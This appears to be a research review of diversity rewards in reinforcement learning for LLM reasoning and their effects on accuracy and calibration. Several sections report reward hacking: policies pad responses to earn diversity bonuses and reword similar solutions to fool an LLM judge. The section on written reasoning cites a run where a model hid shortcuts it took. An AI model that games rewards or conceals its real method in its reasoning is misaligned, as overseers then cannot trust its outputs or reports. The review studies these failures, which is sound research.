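The reward model discourages padding only if it subtracts more than padding adds to the bonus, which is 0.36 in the example above. The diversity bonus can still outweigh the reward model's score. In GSM8K runs with a diversity weight of 2, Chen and colleagues scaled the added identity matrix down to a tenth, which strengthens the preference for variety. The share of distinct four-word sequences rose from 0.54 to 0.88, but pass@1 fell from 76.7% to 63.5%. The figures don't show whether padding had returned.

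A reward model also introduces errors that an answer check avoids. It may score a fluent wrong solution above a clumsy right one, even when a program could check the answer exactly. It may also score algebra above geometry when both are correct, which would make the policy's strategies less varied. The reward model in these experiments had about 1 billion parameters, fewer than the 1.5 billion in the policy it scored.

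Requiring both a correct answer and a good score for the whole response would, in principle, avoid the worst problems of relying on either alone. Chen and colleagues instead consider DQO's need for a reward model a limitation, since developers usually train reasoning models with answer checks. Lee and colleagues class DQO among methods that use such checks. If they ran DQO with answer checks, padding could partly explain why their 7-billion-parameter DQO model was less accurate than the one trained with GRPO.

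### Rewarding variety in wrong answers

Hu, Zhang and colleagues expected their policy to exploit the diversity reward because variety is easier to produce than a correct answer, especially on hard problems. They compared four rules for deciding which responses earn DIVER's bonus.

| Responses that earn the bonus | Response length | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Correct only | Stayed under control | Best of the four |
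| All | Grew very long | Fell severely |
| Wrong only | Grew very long | Fell severely |
| All, with a penalty for length | Growth contained | Still poor |

Longer responses score well because extra text contains word sequences and formulas that the other responses lack. A solution with ten formulas, three of which appear in no other response, has an equational diversity of 0.3. If the policy adds 20 new formulas, relevant or not, 23 of the 30 are unique and the score rises to 0.77. Responses in the main experiments were typically 1,600 to 1,800 tokens long and the limit was 8,192, so the policy had room to add text.

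The length penalty stopped responses from growing longer but did not restore accuracy, because wrong answers could still earn a reward for being unusual.

The bonus was small. In DIVER's main runs, the weight on diversity was 0.1 and the diversity score was capped at 0.65, so a response could gain at most 0.065. If the comparison used the same settings, a wrong answer always earned far less than the 1 point for a right one. But when the rollouts for a problem are all wrong or all correct, GRPO's division by the standard deviation of their rewards cancels out the size of the bonus. If three of four wrong solutions have the same diversity score and the fourth has a higher one, the policy learns to imitate the fourth, its most unusual mistake. Under the correct-only rule, all four score 0 and the policy learns nothing from them.

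The same cancellation limits another of DIVER's safeguards. Hu, Zhang and colleagues lower the weight on diversity as training goes on, but when every response in a group is correct, this has no effect until the weight reaches zero. They found that test scores barely depended on the weight, which is consistent with the cancellation. The cap is more useful in such groups, because responses that have reached it gain nothing from further variety.

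The failure was visible in accuracy and length, but the diversity scores alone could have been misleading. Hu, Zhang and colleagues found that their GRPO baseline, which had no diversity reward, scored higher than DIVER on both textual diversity (0.81 against 0.70) and equational diversity (0.58 against 0.48). Yet with eight attempts per problem, the baseline solved 57.4% on average, against DIVER's 60.8%.

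Rewarding variety only among correct responses removes the reward for varied mistakes, but models can still exploit the reward in other ways. The rule wouldn't have stopped the padding in DQO, because the padded responses were correct.

Liang and colleagues also rely on caps. Their reward counts the transitions and answer candidates that the model marks in its own reasoning, and they report that attempts to gain reward by repeating the markers failed. The formula alone doesn't guarantee this. A response that marks 5 as a candidate 15 times, with no transitions, earns 6.2 points for diversity, compared with 2 for a correct final answer. If the model didn't do this, something besides the caps must have prevented it, perhaps its earlier training to imitate annotated examples.

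### Exploiting the judge that counts strategies

A more direct approach is to have a language model count strategies during training. Lee and colleagues used the open model Qwen3.5-35B-A3B as the judge because a proprietary one would have been expensive to run throughout training. This judge sorted the correct rollouts for each problem into clusters by approach, and each rollout received a reward that depended on the size of its cluster, n. This reward replaced DIVER's measures of wording and equations. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B with eight rollouts per problem.

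They tried three formulas. The table shows what each one gives when eight correct solutions split into clusters of 6 and 2, and how the total compares with that of an even split.

| Reward per solution | In the cluster of 6 | In the cluster of 2 | Total for 6 and 2 | Total for 4 and 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/√n | 0.41 | 0.71 | 3.86 | 4.00 |
| √(3/(n + 2)) | 0.61 | 0.87 | 5.41 | 5.66 |
| 1/n | 0.17 | 0.50 | 2.00 | 2.00 |

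With 1/√n, the total is highest when the solutions are divided evenly among clusters, which matches the aim of approach coverage. The formula in the middle row is a smoothed version, meant to allow for the small number of rollouts. With 1/n, each cluster contributes 1, so the total is the number of strategies, regardless of how evenly the policy uses them.

The totals make the formulas look more different than they are in training. GRPO compares individual rollouts, and all three formulas give a higher reward to a solution in the smaller cluster. If all eight solutions are correct and form two clusters, dividing by the standard deviation gives the same advantages under every formula. In the 6 and 2 split, each solution in the smaller cluster gets an advantage of +1.73 and each of the others gets −0.58. In the even split, every advantage is zero. The advantages differ between formulas only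 when some rollouts are wrong or there are more than two clusters, which may be why the formulas led to similar results.

A model can exploit all of these rewards by wording similar solutions so that they look like different approaches. Eight algebraic solutions in one cluster receive a total reward of 2.83 under 1/√n. If the model words half of them so that the judge wrongly classifies them as a second approach, the total rises to 4.00, the same as for a real even split between algebra and geometry.

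Lee and colleagues measured coverage (cov@16) with both the judge used in training and GPT-5.2, which they had validated against human labels and kept out of training. Pass@1 scores are from OlympiadBench.

| Training | Pass@1 (%) | Coverage, GPT-5.2 | Coverage, training judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 15.2 | 2.302 | 2.031 |
| GRPO | 27.8 | 1.786 | 1.702 |
| 1/√n | 29.7 | 1.426 | 1.657 |
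| Smoothed | 29.4 | 1.499 | 1.786 |
| 1/n | 29.5 | 1.492 | 1.708 |

With the 1/√n reward, coverage fell 18% from the base model's level when measured by the training judge, but 38% when measured by GPT-5.2. All three judge-trained models ended below plain GRPO by GPT-5.2's count, although two ended slightly above it by the training judge's count.

The clearest sign of exploitation is that training against a judge reversed which judge counted more approaches. GPT-5.2 counted more than the training judge in outputs from the base model and the GRPO model, neither of which had trained against a judge, but fewer in outputs from all three models that had. In the 1/√n run, the reversal happened within the first few steps. Lee and colleagues conclude that the policy learned to produce differences that only the training judge counted as new approaches. Accuracy did not reveal the problem, since all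 three judge-trained models had a higher pass@1 than the GRPO model.

The evidence that the reward failed to preserve strategies is stronger than the evidence for why it failed. The three models' coverage was 0.21 to 0.28 below the average of Lee and colleagues' three GRPO seeds, a gap of more than two standard deviations. The early reversal makes exploitation of the judge the most likely explanation, but successful exploitation should raise the training judge's score, and coverage fell below the base model's level even by that judge's count. Judges can also disagree this much without exploitation, as GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 5 did over the model trained with DIVER's wording reward. A third judge's count for these models would help confirm that exploitation was the cause. The experiment covers only one model size.

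None of the attempted remedies worked. Smoothing the reward left coverage, as counted by GPT-5.2, below GRPO's, and changing the amount of smoothing made no difference. A held-out judge can reveal the problem but doesn't give the policy a better reward to train on.

The result matters for uniqueness-aware training, which also relies on a language model to group rollouts by approach. That method has less room for exploitation because it has no effect when every rollout is correct. Its developers' small hand check against human methods is also useful, because a policy can't influence it by exploiting the language model's judgments.

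### What the written reasoning still reveals

Many diversity rewards depend on the text a model writes before its answer. Developers also read this text to see how the model reached the answer and whether it took a shortcut, such as exploiting a flaw in a test. If training rewards some kinds of reasoning text over others, the text may become a less reliable guide to what the model did.

This risk is an inference, and the closest evidence involves a penalty rather than a diversity reward. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally reached the model's written reasoning. The model openly discussed 61% fewer shortcuts, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Google cites this result as a reason not to penalise what a model writes in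 its reasoning.

A diversity reward doesn't directly discourage admitting a shortcut, as that penalty did, so its effect on honesty could be much smaller or absent. Any distortion would also take a different form. A policy could find the distance of 5 by algebra and then present the result as a geometric argument because that version receives a higher reward, which would mislead readers about how the model reached its answer. Liang and colleagues reward transitions such as "wait" and "alternatively". A policy trained this way may write them even when it is confident in its answer, which would mislead readers who take them as signs of uncertainty.

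The risk that a model will describe one method while using another is lower when the reward does not depend on the reasoning. Multi-Answer RL compares only the listed answers, and pass@k training uses only whether answers are correct. Both can still change the reasoning indirectly, but neither directly rewards a false description of the method.

Researchers could test for the problem by training two copies of a model, one with a diversity reward and one with plain GRPO, and then putting hints to the answer in some prompts. If the first model used the hints as often as the second but mentioned them less, the diversity reward would have made its reasoning less informative.

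## What added variety costs or gains in correctness

A model that produces more varied solutions can be less accurate on a single attempt but solve more problems over many attempts.

| | First problem | Second problem | Pass@1 | Pass@2 | Pass@10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Model 2 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.83 |

Model 1 is the better choice for someone who takes only one answer, but model 2 is ahead from the second attempt on. Extra attempts make up for model 2's lower accuracy on the first problem and raise its chance of solving the second, which model 1 never solves.

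That advantage depends on having a checker that can identify the right answer. Suppose model 2 gives one particular wrong answer to the second problem 40% of the time. Over ten attempts, the right answer would appear more often than that wrong one only about 4% of the time. A user who picks the most common answer would therefore almost always get the second problem wrong, and the two models would score about the same.

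Majority voting can still benefit from variety if different approaches produce different wrong answers but the same correct one. This may be why majority voting improved when Lee and colleagues mixed candidates from four plans.

### Rewarding variety only among correct answers

Gai, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM Reasoning*, argue that a model can gain variety without losing accuracy on single attempts. They define correctness, C, as the total probability of all correct responses. They measure variety among correct responses with

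σ = (sum of π(y)² over correct responses)/C² − 1,

where a lower value means more variety. If we count algebra and geometry as one response each, the reference model from the distance problem (algebra 0.30, geometry 0.10) has C = 0.40 and σ = −0.375. Without the minus sign, this is the chance that two random correct solutions differ. But the theory treats every distinct text as a separate response, so a reworded algebraic solution also counts as variety.

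A common way to add variety is an entropy bonus, which rewards a policy for being less predictable. In Gai and colleagues' theory, it subtracts γ × log π_ref(y) from the reward of every response, right or wrong. The best policy then gives each response a probability proportional to

π_ref(y)^(1 − γ/β) × exp(R(y)/β).

Because the power is below 1, it raises the probability of rare responses relative to common ones. This hurts accuracy when a model makes many different mistakes that are each rare. The table shows the ideal policy for the distance problem at β = 0.2 and γ = 0.1 if the 60% of answers that are wrong are sixty different mistakes at 1% each.

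| Reward | Algebra (%) | Geometry (%) | Wrong (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right or wrong only | 74.2 | 24.7 | 1.0 |
| Bonus for every response | 60.6 | 35.0 | 4.5 |
| Bonus for correct responses only | 63.1 | 36.4 | 0.5 |

Both bonuses lower the ratio of algebra to geometry from 3:1 to about 1.7:1, but the first also makes mistakes more than four times as common. The central idea of differential smoothing is to limit the bonus to correct responses.

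Gai and colleagues prove that for any policy trained with a bonus for every response, some setting of the correct-only bonus produces a policy that is at least as accurate, at least as varied, and no further from the reference model. The proof assumes access to the true reward of every possible response during training. It compares the two methods at the same ratio γ/β and the same correctness, and shows that the correct-only policy has moved no further from the reference model. If it has moved less, the remaining distance can be used to raise accuracy.

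The theorem shows that the two policies have equal variety, not that one has more. With the same γ/β, both use the correct solutions in the same proportions, as in the table. (The printed theorem reverses the inequality for σ, but this doesn't matter because the two values are equal.) The theorem also doesn't prove an improvement over training without a bonus. If γ is zero, it shows only that the new method can match ordinary training. It requires a KL penalty, which most of the maths experiments left out.

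The full method, DS-GRPO, also adjusts the advantage of wrong responses. It adds −γₚ × log π(y) to the advantage of a correct response and +γₙ × log π(y) for a wrong one, where π is the policy that generated the rollouts. This raises the advantage most for unusual correct responses and lowers it most for unusual wrong ones. The remaining errors may then concentrate on a few common wrong answers, which would make majority voting less reliable.

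On five maths tests, models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters gained 0.2 to 2.9 points over GRPO at pass@1 and 0.5 to 6.7 points at pass@64. The largest gain, 6.7 points on AIME 2024, is about two problems. On Countdown, a puzzle in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target, a 3-billion-parameter model gained about 4 points at every number of attempts tested.

A longer comparison with a base model gave a less uniform result. The table shows the change in the percentage of problems solved.

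| Attempts | 1 | 16 | 128 | 1,024 | 8,192 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO minus base model | +9.5 | +7.5 | +10.3 | +5.1 | −3.8 |
| DS-GRPO minus base model | +12.7 | +7.4 | +9.8 | +6.8 | +1.6 |

DS-GRPO did better than GRPO at the smallest and largest numbers of attempts, but slightly worse between 16 and 128. Only DS-GRPO stayed above the base model at 8,192 attempts. Some of the benefit probably doesn't come from variety, since changing only the treatment of wrong answers also beat GRPO at every number of attempts tested.

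### When an entropy bonus helps

Gai and colleagues also tested an ordinary entropy bonus on four tasks. They asked a language model how many distinct solution methods each problem had and compared the average count with the change in pass@8.

| Task | Estimated methods per problem | GRPO pass@8 | With entropy bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knights and Knaves (logic puzzles) | 1.5 | 47.1 | 38.1 |
| Maths | 3.7 | 78.6 | 72.6 |
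| Countdown with three numbers | 6.5 | 97.7 | 98.7 |
| Countdown with three or four numbers | 15.7 | 73.4 | 76.8 |

They conclude that an entropy bonus suits tasks with many solutions and an entropy penalty suits tasks with few. The pattern is plausible, but it rests on four tasks, and the models and training settings also differed between tasks. In a counterexample from Chen and colleagues, a bonus for unpredictable tokens beat GRPO on GSM8K, even though very few GSM8K problems have several feasible approaches.

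### Diversity and reasoning potential

Yao, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Diversity-Aware Policy Optimization for Large Language Model Reasoning*, asked whether models that reason in more varied ways have more to gain from reward training. They define Potential@16 as the share of problems a model solves at least once in 16 random attempts, out of those it gets wrong when it always picks the most probable next token. If a model gets 200 problems wrong that way and solves 120 of them in the random attempts, its Potential@16 is 0.6.

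A test of 12 models on 500 competition problems measured variety as the share of distinct equations. Among models with a pass@1 above 40%, variety accounted for 81% of the variance in potential. Weaker models showed no clear relationship between the two.

This is weak evidence that variety improves training. A model whose attempts differ more is more likely to correct an initial mistake by chance, so we would expect some correlation. Potential@16 is also only a proxy for the gain from training. Yao and colleagues trained two base models, which is too few to test whether models with higher Potential@16 improve more.

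Their training method adds an entropy bonus for each token and averages it over the response so that longer responses don't earn more simply for having more tokens. Based on its slope, the bonus raises the probability of any sampled token that the policy currently gives less than 1/e, or about 37%. The bonus applies only to correct responses because in a wrong one it would reinforce the unlikely steps of a mistake.

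The researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on GSM8K and averaged pass@1 over four maths tests.

| Responses that earn the bonus | Weight | Average pass@1 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary GRPO) | 0 | 62.2 |
| Correct only | 0.01 | 64.4 |
| Correct only | 0.02 | 62.8 |
| Correct only | 0.05 | 61.7 |
| All | 0.01 | 63.2 |

The best version gained 2.2 points, which Yao and colleagues report as a relative improvement of 3.5%. Accuracy rose on all four tests. The gain depended heavily on the weight of the bonus, and at 0.05 the model did worse than with no bonus. Rewarding all responses still helped, but less than half as much. A 1.5-billion-parameter model improved from 56.1% to 57.4%.

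The bonus also raised the share of distinct equations on GSM8K from 75% to 79%, still below the base model's 92%. DIVER's results showed that new equations don't necessarily mean new strategies, so the accuracy gain may have come from better exploration during training rather than a wider range of methods afterwards.

### Training on puzzles and testing on maths

In *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary*, Maniparambil, Karuvally and colleagues (2026) tested whether variety helps a model carry skills from one subject to another. They trained OLMo3-7B, an open model, on four kinds of logic puzzle and tested it on hard maths. They first trained it to imitate correct puzzle solutions from a stronger model, then used GSPO, a relative of GRPO that limits changes in the probability of whole responses rather than of single tokens.

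One version also received a novelty bonus for correct solutions that the imitation-trained model considered unlikely. Each solution's novelty score is the average surprisal of its 100 least likely tokens under that model. The bonus is 0.1 times the number of standard deviations by which this score is above or below the mean for the other correct solutions to the same puzzle, capped at 0.2 in either direction. The imitation-trained model stays fixed, so the definition of novelty doesn't change as the policy learns.

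The table gives maths scores on OlymMATH-Hard, a set of 100 olympiad-level problems, and single-attempt scores on the puzzles.

| Training | Maths, pass@1 | Maths, pass@32 | Bridges | Pattern | Undead | Galaxies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 2.7 | 23.0 | 28.0 | 34.3 | 22.5 | 45.0 |
| GSPO | 2.8 | 29.0 | 79.5 | 53.5 | 57.0 | 65.0 |
| GSPO with novelty bonus | 3.2 | 36.0 | 46.0 | 66.7 | 47.0 | 67.5 |

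The novelty bonus added 7 points at pass@32 and almost nothing at pass@1. On the training task, two kinds of puzzle improved, but the average over all four fell from 64% to 57%, mostly because of Bridges.

The maths gain may be due to chance. The version with the bonus solved 16 problems that plain GSPO missed, but missed nine that plain GSPO solved. If the methods were equally good, a split at least this favourable to the bonus would occur about 11% of the time. The version with the bonus succeeded in only 24 of 512 attempts at those 16 problems, so it probably solved many of them just once.

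Maniparambil and colleagues attribute the gain to the model recovering from its mistakes. They trained a classifier to label passages of reasoning by function, such as calculating, checking or backtracking. Plain GSPO cut backtracking on the maths problems from 0.41 passages per response to 0.08, and the novelty bonus restored it to 0.41. This fits their explanation, but only three of the 24 successful attempts contained one of the recovery patterns they had defined.

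The study doesn't settle whether a novelty bonus is better than an entropy bonus. The researchers compared them only in a smaller pilot, with two kinds of puzzle and shorter responses, and both reached 28.0% at pass@32. The entropy run peaked at step 5 and then got worse, while the novelty run remained stable until step 20. They chose the novelty bonus for the full-sized run because of this stability.

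### Approaches the model can carry out

Variety is unlikely to help if the model can't carry out the alternative approaches. If it solves a problem in 70% of its algebraic attempts and none of its geometric ones, switching half its attempts from algebra to geometry cuts pass@1 from 70% to 35%.

Lee and colleagues tested this with imitation rather than reward. A larger model wrote three solutions to each training problem in a single response. The solutions used different approaches in one dataset and presented the same approach in three formats in the other. The researchers kept only problems for which all the solutions in both datasets were correct, then trained a copy of Qwen3-4B on each dataset. When asked for one solution, the two copies were about equally accurate (69.0% and 68.3%).

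When asked for three solutions to each OlympiadBench problem, the copy trained on different approaches averaged 67.6% accuracy, compared with 55.5% for the other copy. The share of problems with at least one correct solution rose much less, from 65.8% to 69.8%. Most of the gain therefore came from getting more of the three solutions right on problems the other copy could already solve at least once. On AIME, average accuracy rose by 2.2 points, but the share of problems with at least one correct solution fell by 1.7 points.

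Training on different approaches helped Qwen3-4B more when it could carry out those approaches. On problems where it could reach the answer by following each of several plans, the training added 11.7 points (95% confidence interval 7.3 to 16.1). On 30 problems where a stronger model could follow several plans but Qwen3-4B could not, the gain was 3.5 points (interval −0.4 to 7.5).

Chance is unlikely to explain the difference between these gains, but the cause is less certain. The 30 problems were probably harder in general, and a model may gain little on hard problems whatever makes them hard. Giving the model worked examples of the missing approaches and then repeating the test would help separate the two explanations.

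### Changes in accuracy across the studies

The table shows how accuracy changed, in percentage points, when researchers added a method for increasing or preserving variety. Each row measures the change against a baseline from the same study as the method. The tests, models and numbers of attempts differ between rows, so the sizes of the changes can't be compared.

| Study and method | Model | Task | Pass@1 | Pass@k |
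|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gai and colleagues, differential smoothing | 1.5B to 8B | Five maths tests | +0.2 to +2.9 | +0.5 to +6.7 (k = 64) |
| Yao and colleagues, entropy bonus on correct responses | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Four maths tests | +2.2 | – |
| Maniparambil and colleagues, novelty bonus | OLMo3-7B | OlymMATH-Hard | +0.4 | +7.0 (k = 32) |
| Li and colleagues, DARLING | Qwen3-14B | Four maths competitions | +3.9 | +10.2 (k = 128) |
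| Zhang and colleagues, strategy bonus | 4B | Optimisation programs | +1.4 | +3.0 (k = 8) |
| Chen and colleagues, DQO | 1.5B | GSM8K | −0.5 | +3.3 (k = 10) |
| Lee and colleagues, rerun of DQO | Qwen2.5-3B | OlympiadBench | −2.7 | −2.2 (k = 32) |
| Lee and colleagues, rerun of DIVER (wording) | Qwen2.5-3B | OlympiadBench | +0.3 | +1.3 (k = 32) |
| Lee and colleagues, rerun of DIVER (equations) | Qwen2.5-3B | OlympiadBench | +0.9 | +0.1 (k = 32) |
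| Li, Zhou and colleagues, forward KL | Llama-3.1-8B | BIRD database queries | +1.9 | +3.9 (k = 16) |
| Li, Galhotra and Cardie, TAR | 1.5B | Six maths tests | +3.3 | +0.9 (k = 8) |
| Moussa and colleagues, EliteReplay | Qwen3.5 4B | BIRD database queries | −4.4 | +6.3 (k = 128) |

The rerun results are averages over three training seeds. The forward-KL row scores the model's most probable answer instead of using pass@1, and EliteReplay's baseline is a model trained to imitate the same stored solutions before GRPO.

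Single-attempt accuracy rose with four methods that give a diversity bonus only to correct answers: differential smoothing, Yao and colleagues' entropy bonus, DARLING and the strategy bonus. It also rose with forward KL and TAR, which have no such bonus. It barely changed with the novelty bonus or in the DIVER reruns, although these also reward only correct answers. It fell with DQO, which also rewards wrong answers, and with EliteReplay, which trains on stored solutions throughout. The response format can also lower accuracy. In one case, asking for a list of diagnoses made the first answer less reliable.

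These associations come from comparing studies that differ in many other ways. Yao and colleagues provide better evidence because they changed only which responses could earn the bonus. Accuracy gained 1.2 points more when only correct responses could earn it. The difference was larger in the same comparison during DIVER's development, where accuracy fell severely when wrong answers could earn the bonus.

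A bonus given only to correct answers can still make training collapse if it is too large. The unlikeliness reward from He and colleagues is such a bonus, and they used a weight of 0.25 for Lean proofs. When Gai and colleagues applied it to Countdown, the best weight was 0.05, and at 0.15 or above training collapsed and accuracy dropped to zero.

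## What added variety does to calibration

A user who gets several different answers needs to know how much to trust each one. Added variety can make a model's confidence more or less reliable, depending first on whether the final answers vary or only the reasoning that leads to them.

### Varied answers and varied routes

Suppose a model answers each of many questions ten times, and the samples always split 8 to 2 between two answers. The more common answer is right on 80% of the questions, and the other is right on the rest. If the model's confidence in an answer is measured as that answer's share of the samples, it is perfectly calibrated. If a reward for varied answers then pushes the split to 5 to 5, confidence in the originally more common answer falls to 50%, although that answer is still right 80% of the time.

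This damage doesn't always show up in ECE. If every sample counts as one answer, ECE stays at 0 while the Brier score rises from 0.16 to 0.25.

The same push would help an overconfident model. If the more common answer had been right on only half the questions, 5 to 5 would have been the calibrated split. *Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) bases its training objective on a similar idea. It replaces the single reward with a distribution over possible rewards and scores sets of actions, so the amount of variety depends on how uncertain the reward is.

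Varied reasoning leaves this confidence unchanged if every method reaches the same answer, and it can improve calibration if the methods fail on different problems. Suppose algebra gives the same wrong answer on every attempt at 30% of problems, geometry does so on a different 30%, and each method is always right on the rest. A model that uses only algebra is 100% confident and 70% accurate, so its calibration error is 0.3. A model that uses each method half the time gives one answer on the 40% of problems where both work and splits evenly between two answers on the rest. It is always right when it is 100% confident and right half the time when it is 50% confident, so its calibration error is 0, though its single-attempt accuracy is still 70%.

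These are deductions from the definitions with idealised numbers, and real methods make many of the same errors as each other. Still, they suggest that it matters which responses can earn a diversity bonus. On a problem with one right answer, a bonus given only to correct responses can't reward a policy for giving different final answers, whereas DQO's bonus can because wrong answers also earn it.

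Variety among wrong answers can be useful too. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) gives a right answer more reward when other samples agree with it, and a wrong answer more when they disagree. The average reward is highest when right answers agree and wrong answers differ, since mistakes that differ from one another can't be mistaken for a consensus. Used alone, this reward can make right answers less likely. If four samples for the distance problem are 5, 6, 7 and 8, no two agree, so the right answer gets the least reward. The method therefore adds the usual reward for correctness. Gai and colleagues' differential smoothing may instead make wrong answers less varied, because it penalises unusual mistakes most.

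Rewarding a model when its rollouts agree makes that agreement a worse guide to correctness. In *From the Inside Out*, Yang, Xia and colleagues (2026) studied training without an answer key, which treats the most common answer among the rollouts as the right one. When they trained Qwen2.5-7B this way on AIME 2024, the share of rollouts that gave the most common answer rose much faster than in training with the true answers, but accuracy stalled. The standard method without an answer key reached 22.1% accuracy, compared with 62.7% for training on the true answers. Their remedy gives less weight to problems whose rollouts contain very few distinct answers. Together with a better voting rule, it raised accuracy only to 23.5%.

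Models can also agree on wrong answers without any such training. *sGPO* (2026) sampled eight answers to each maths problem and used their agreement to estimate how easy the problem was. Of the problems that looked easiest, 92% were easy, but 21% of those that looked next easiest had no right answer among the eight.

### Whether ordinary reward training causes overconfidence

If reward training leaves models overconfident, making their answers more varied could help correct this. A right-or-wrong reward does not depend on confidence, as *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) points out, so it penalizes a confident mistake no more than a hesitant one and does not encourage caution.

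*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) offers a theory of why models may be well calibrated before reward training. Learning to predict text should calibrate how often a model gives each answer, with answers grouped by meaning, if the model can tell those frequencies from the question alone. The theory predicts that calibration can break under reward training, which has a different objective from text prediction, and when the model uses a chain of thought, which makes the final answer harder to foresee from the question.

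*Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (Ma, Wen and colleagues, 2026) makes the stronger claim that overconfidence is built into reward training. Its mode-collapse proposition states that, without a term that rewards unpredictability, any policy with the highest possible accuracy gives all its probability to a single correct response. The proof shows only that one policy with the highest possible accuracy does this. A policy that mixes correct algebraic and geometric solutions is just as accurate, as Dymetman's analysis of right-or-wrong rewards also implies.

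Collapse wouldn't cause miscalibration on the training problems either, since a policy that always writes the same correct solution is 100% confident and 100% right. But Ma and colleagues argue that the policy stays just as confident on new, similar problems, where its answer may be wrong.

They measured this mainly with a third kind of confidence, the product of the probabilities the model gives to the tokens in its response. By this measure, varied routes do lower confidence. If a policy writes one algebraic text half the time and one geometric text the other half, each text has a probability of 50%, even though the answer is always 5.

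GRPO raised the average token-probability confidence of Qwen3-8B from about 0.88 to above 0.98, but expected calibration error (ECE) over five maths tests fell from 0.311 to 0.248 for token probabilities and from 0.435 to 0.372 for stated confidence. The evidence of harm is that positive calibration error, which counts only the groups of answers where confidence exceeds accuracy, rose from 0.312 to 0.362 for token probabilities, though it fell from 0.426 to 0.363 for stated confidence. By the printed formula, positive calibration error can't exceed ECE, but 0.362 is well above 0.248, so Ma and colleagues must have calculated one of the two differently.

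Two other groups measured models' stated confidence before and after training that scored answers as right or wrong, on familiar and unfamiliar tasks. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-7B on trivia questions with some of the evidence removed, and separately on maths. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, trained Qwen3-8B on maths.

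| Study and training data | Tested on | Accuracy before (%) | Accuracy after (%) | ECE before | ECE after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Damani and colleagues, trivia | Same trivia task | 39.7 | 63.0 | 0.53 | 0.37 |
| Damani and colleagues, trivia | Six other tests | 53.3 | 53.9 | 0.40 | 0.46 |
| Damani and colleagues, maths | Maths | 56.1 | 72.9 | 0.39 | 0.26 |
| Damani and colleagues, maths | Five other tests | 47.8 | 52.5 | 0.45 | 0.49 |
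| Wang, Luo and colleagues, maths | Maths | 59.3 | 64.2 | 0.34 | 0.32 |
| Wang, Luo and colleagues, maths | General reasoning | 45.4 | 43.9 | 0.47 | 0.52 |

In all three experiments, calibration error fell on the kind of task used in training and rose on other tasks. The trivia results suggest that this happened because training led to nearly full confidence in every answer, right or wrong. After training, expected calibration error matched the share of wrong answers (0.37 at 63% accuracy and 0.46 at 54%), as it would if a model always stated 100% confidence. The error therefore fell where accuracy rose a lot and grew where accuracy barely changed.

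GRPO can also cause overconfidence about events that are partly random. In *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (2025), models learned to state the probability of a yes-or-no outcome in 20 categories, each with its own true rate. With GRPO, they came to state the highest available probability when the true rate was above 50% and the lowest when it was below, resulting in an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.24. ECE stayed below 0.01 with PPO, RLOO (a variant of REINFORCE), or GRPO without the division by the standard deviation of rewards.

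An example shows how the division could do this. Suppose the true rate is 70%, the model states about 90%, and the reward is a Brier score. Without the division, the model gets a small push upwards each time the event happens and a large push downwards each time it doesn't, so it settles at 70%. Dividing by the standard deviation makes the two pushes equal in size, so the stated probability rises because the upward pushes are more frequent.

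A KL penalty guarantees little protection for calibration unless it keeps the policy very close to the reference model. *Beyond Reverse KL* (2023) proves that the ECE of two policies can differ by at most 2√(2D), where D is the KL divergence between their answers. This limit is 0.28 when D is 0.01, but it reaches 1, the largest possible ECE, when D is 0.125, so it rules nothing out at larger values of D.

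### Rewarding accurate confidence

Damani and colleagues addressed overconfidence by asking the model to state a confidence q with its answer and changing the reward to

R = correct − (q − correct)²,

where "correct" is 1 or 0 and the subtracted term is the Brier score.

They prove that this reward favours giving the answer most likely to be right and honestly reporting its chances. If an answer has a chance p of being right, reporting p earns p − p(1 − p), or p², on average, so a higher p always earns more. Some other penalties lack this property. With a logarithmic penalty, an answer with a 10% chance of being right, reported at 10% confidence, earns about −0.23 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer reported at 0% confidence earns 0.

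On the trivia task, expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.03 with the new reward and 0.37 with the ordinary one, while accuracy was almost the same (62.1% and 63.0%). On the six other tests, ECE was 0.21 with the new reward and 0.46 with the ordinary one. When the models were trained on maths, the figures on maths tests were 0.10 and 0.26. Prompting the ordinarily trained model to begin by analysing its uncertainty lowered its ECE on trivia only from 0.37 to 0.34, so most of the improvement came from the reward.

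Accurate stated confidence also helps a user choose among varied answers. When Damani and colleagues weighted each answer's vote by its stated confidence, accuracy was higher than with plain majority voting. On trivia questions, the model's confidences in different answers from separate samples summed to about 1, as they should when only one answer can be right. On unfamiliar tasks, the sums were often above 1.

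Ma and colleagues object that accuracy and calibration conflict when a single reward combines them. Suppose half the rollouts for a problem are right. The right ones average 90% confidence and the wrong ones 70%, so average confidence is 80% and accuracy is 50%. Training for accuracy makes the right rollouts more common, which raises average confidence, but better calibration seems to require lowering it. Ma and colleagues prove that the accuracy and calibration updates oppose each other whenever a policy is overconfident and its right rollouts tend to be more confident than its wrong ones.

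However, their main derivation holds accuracy fixed when calculating the calibration update. In the example, if training raises accuracy to 75%, average confidence rises only to 85%, and the gap shrinks from 0.30 to 0.10. As long as each kind of rollout keeps its own confidence level, making correct rollouts more common cannot widen the gap for an overconfident policy. The conflict arises only if the policy lowers its average confidence by producing more hesitant rollouts, which are more often wrong.

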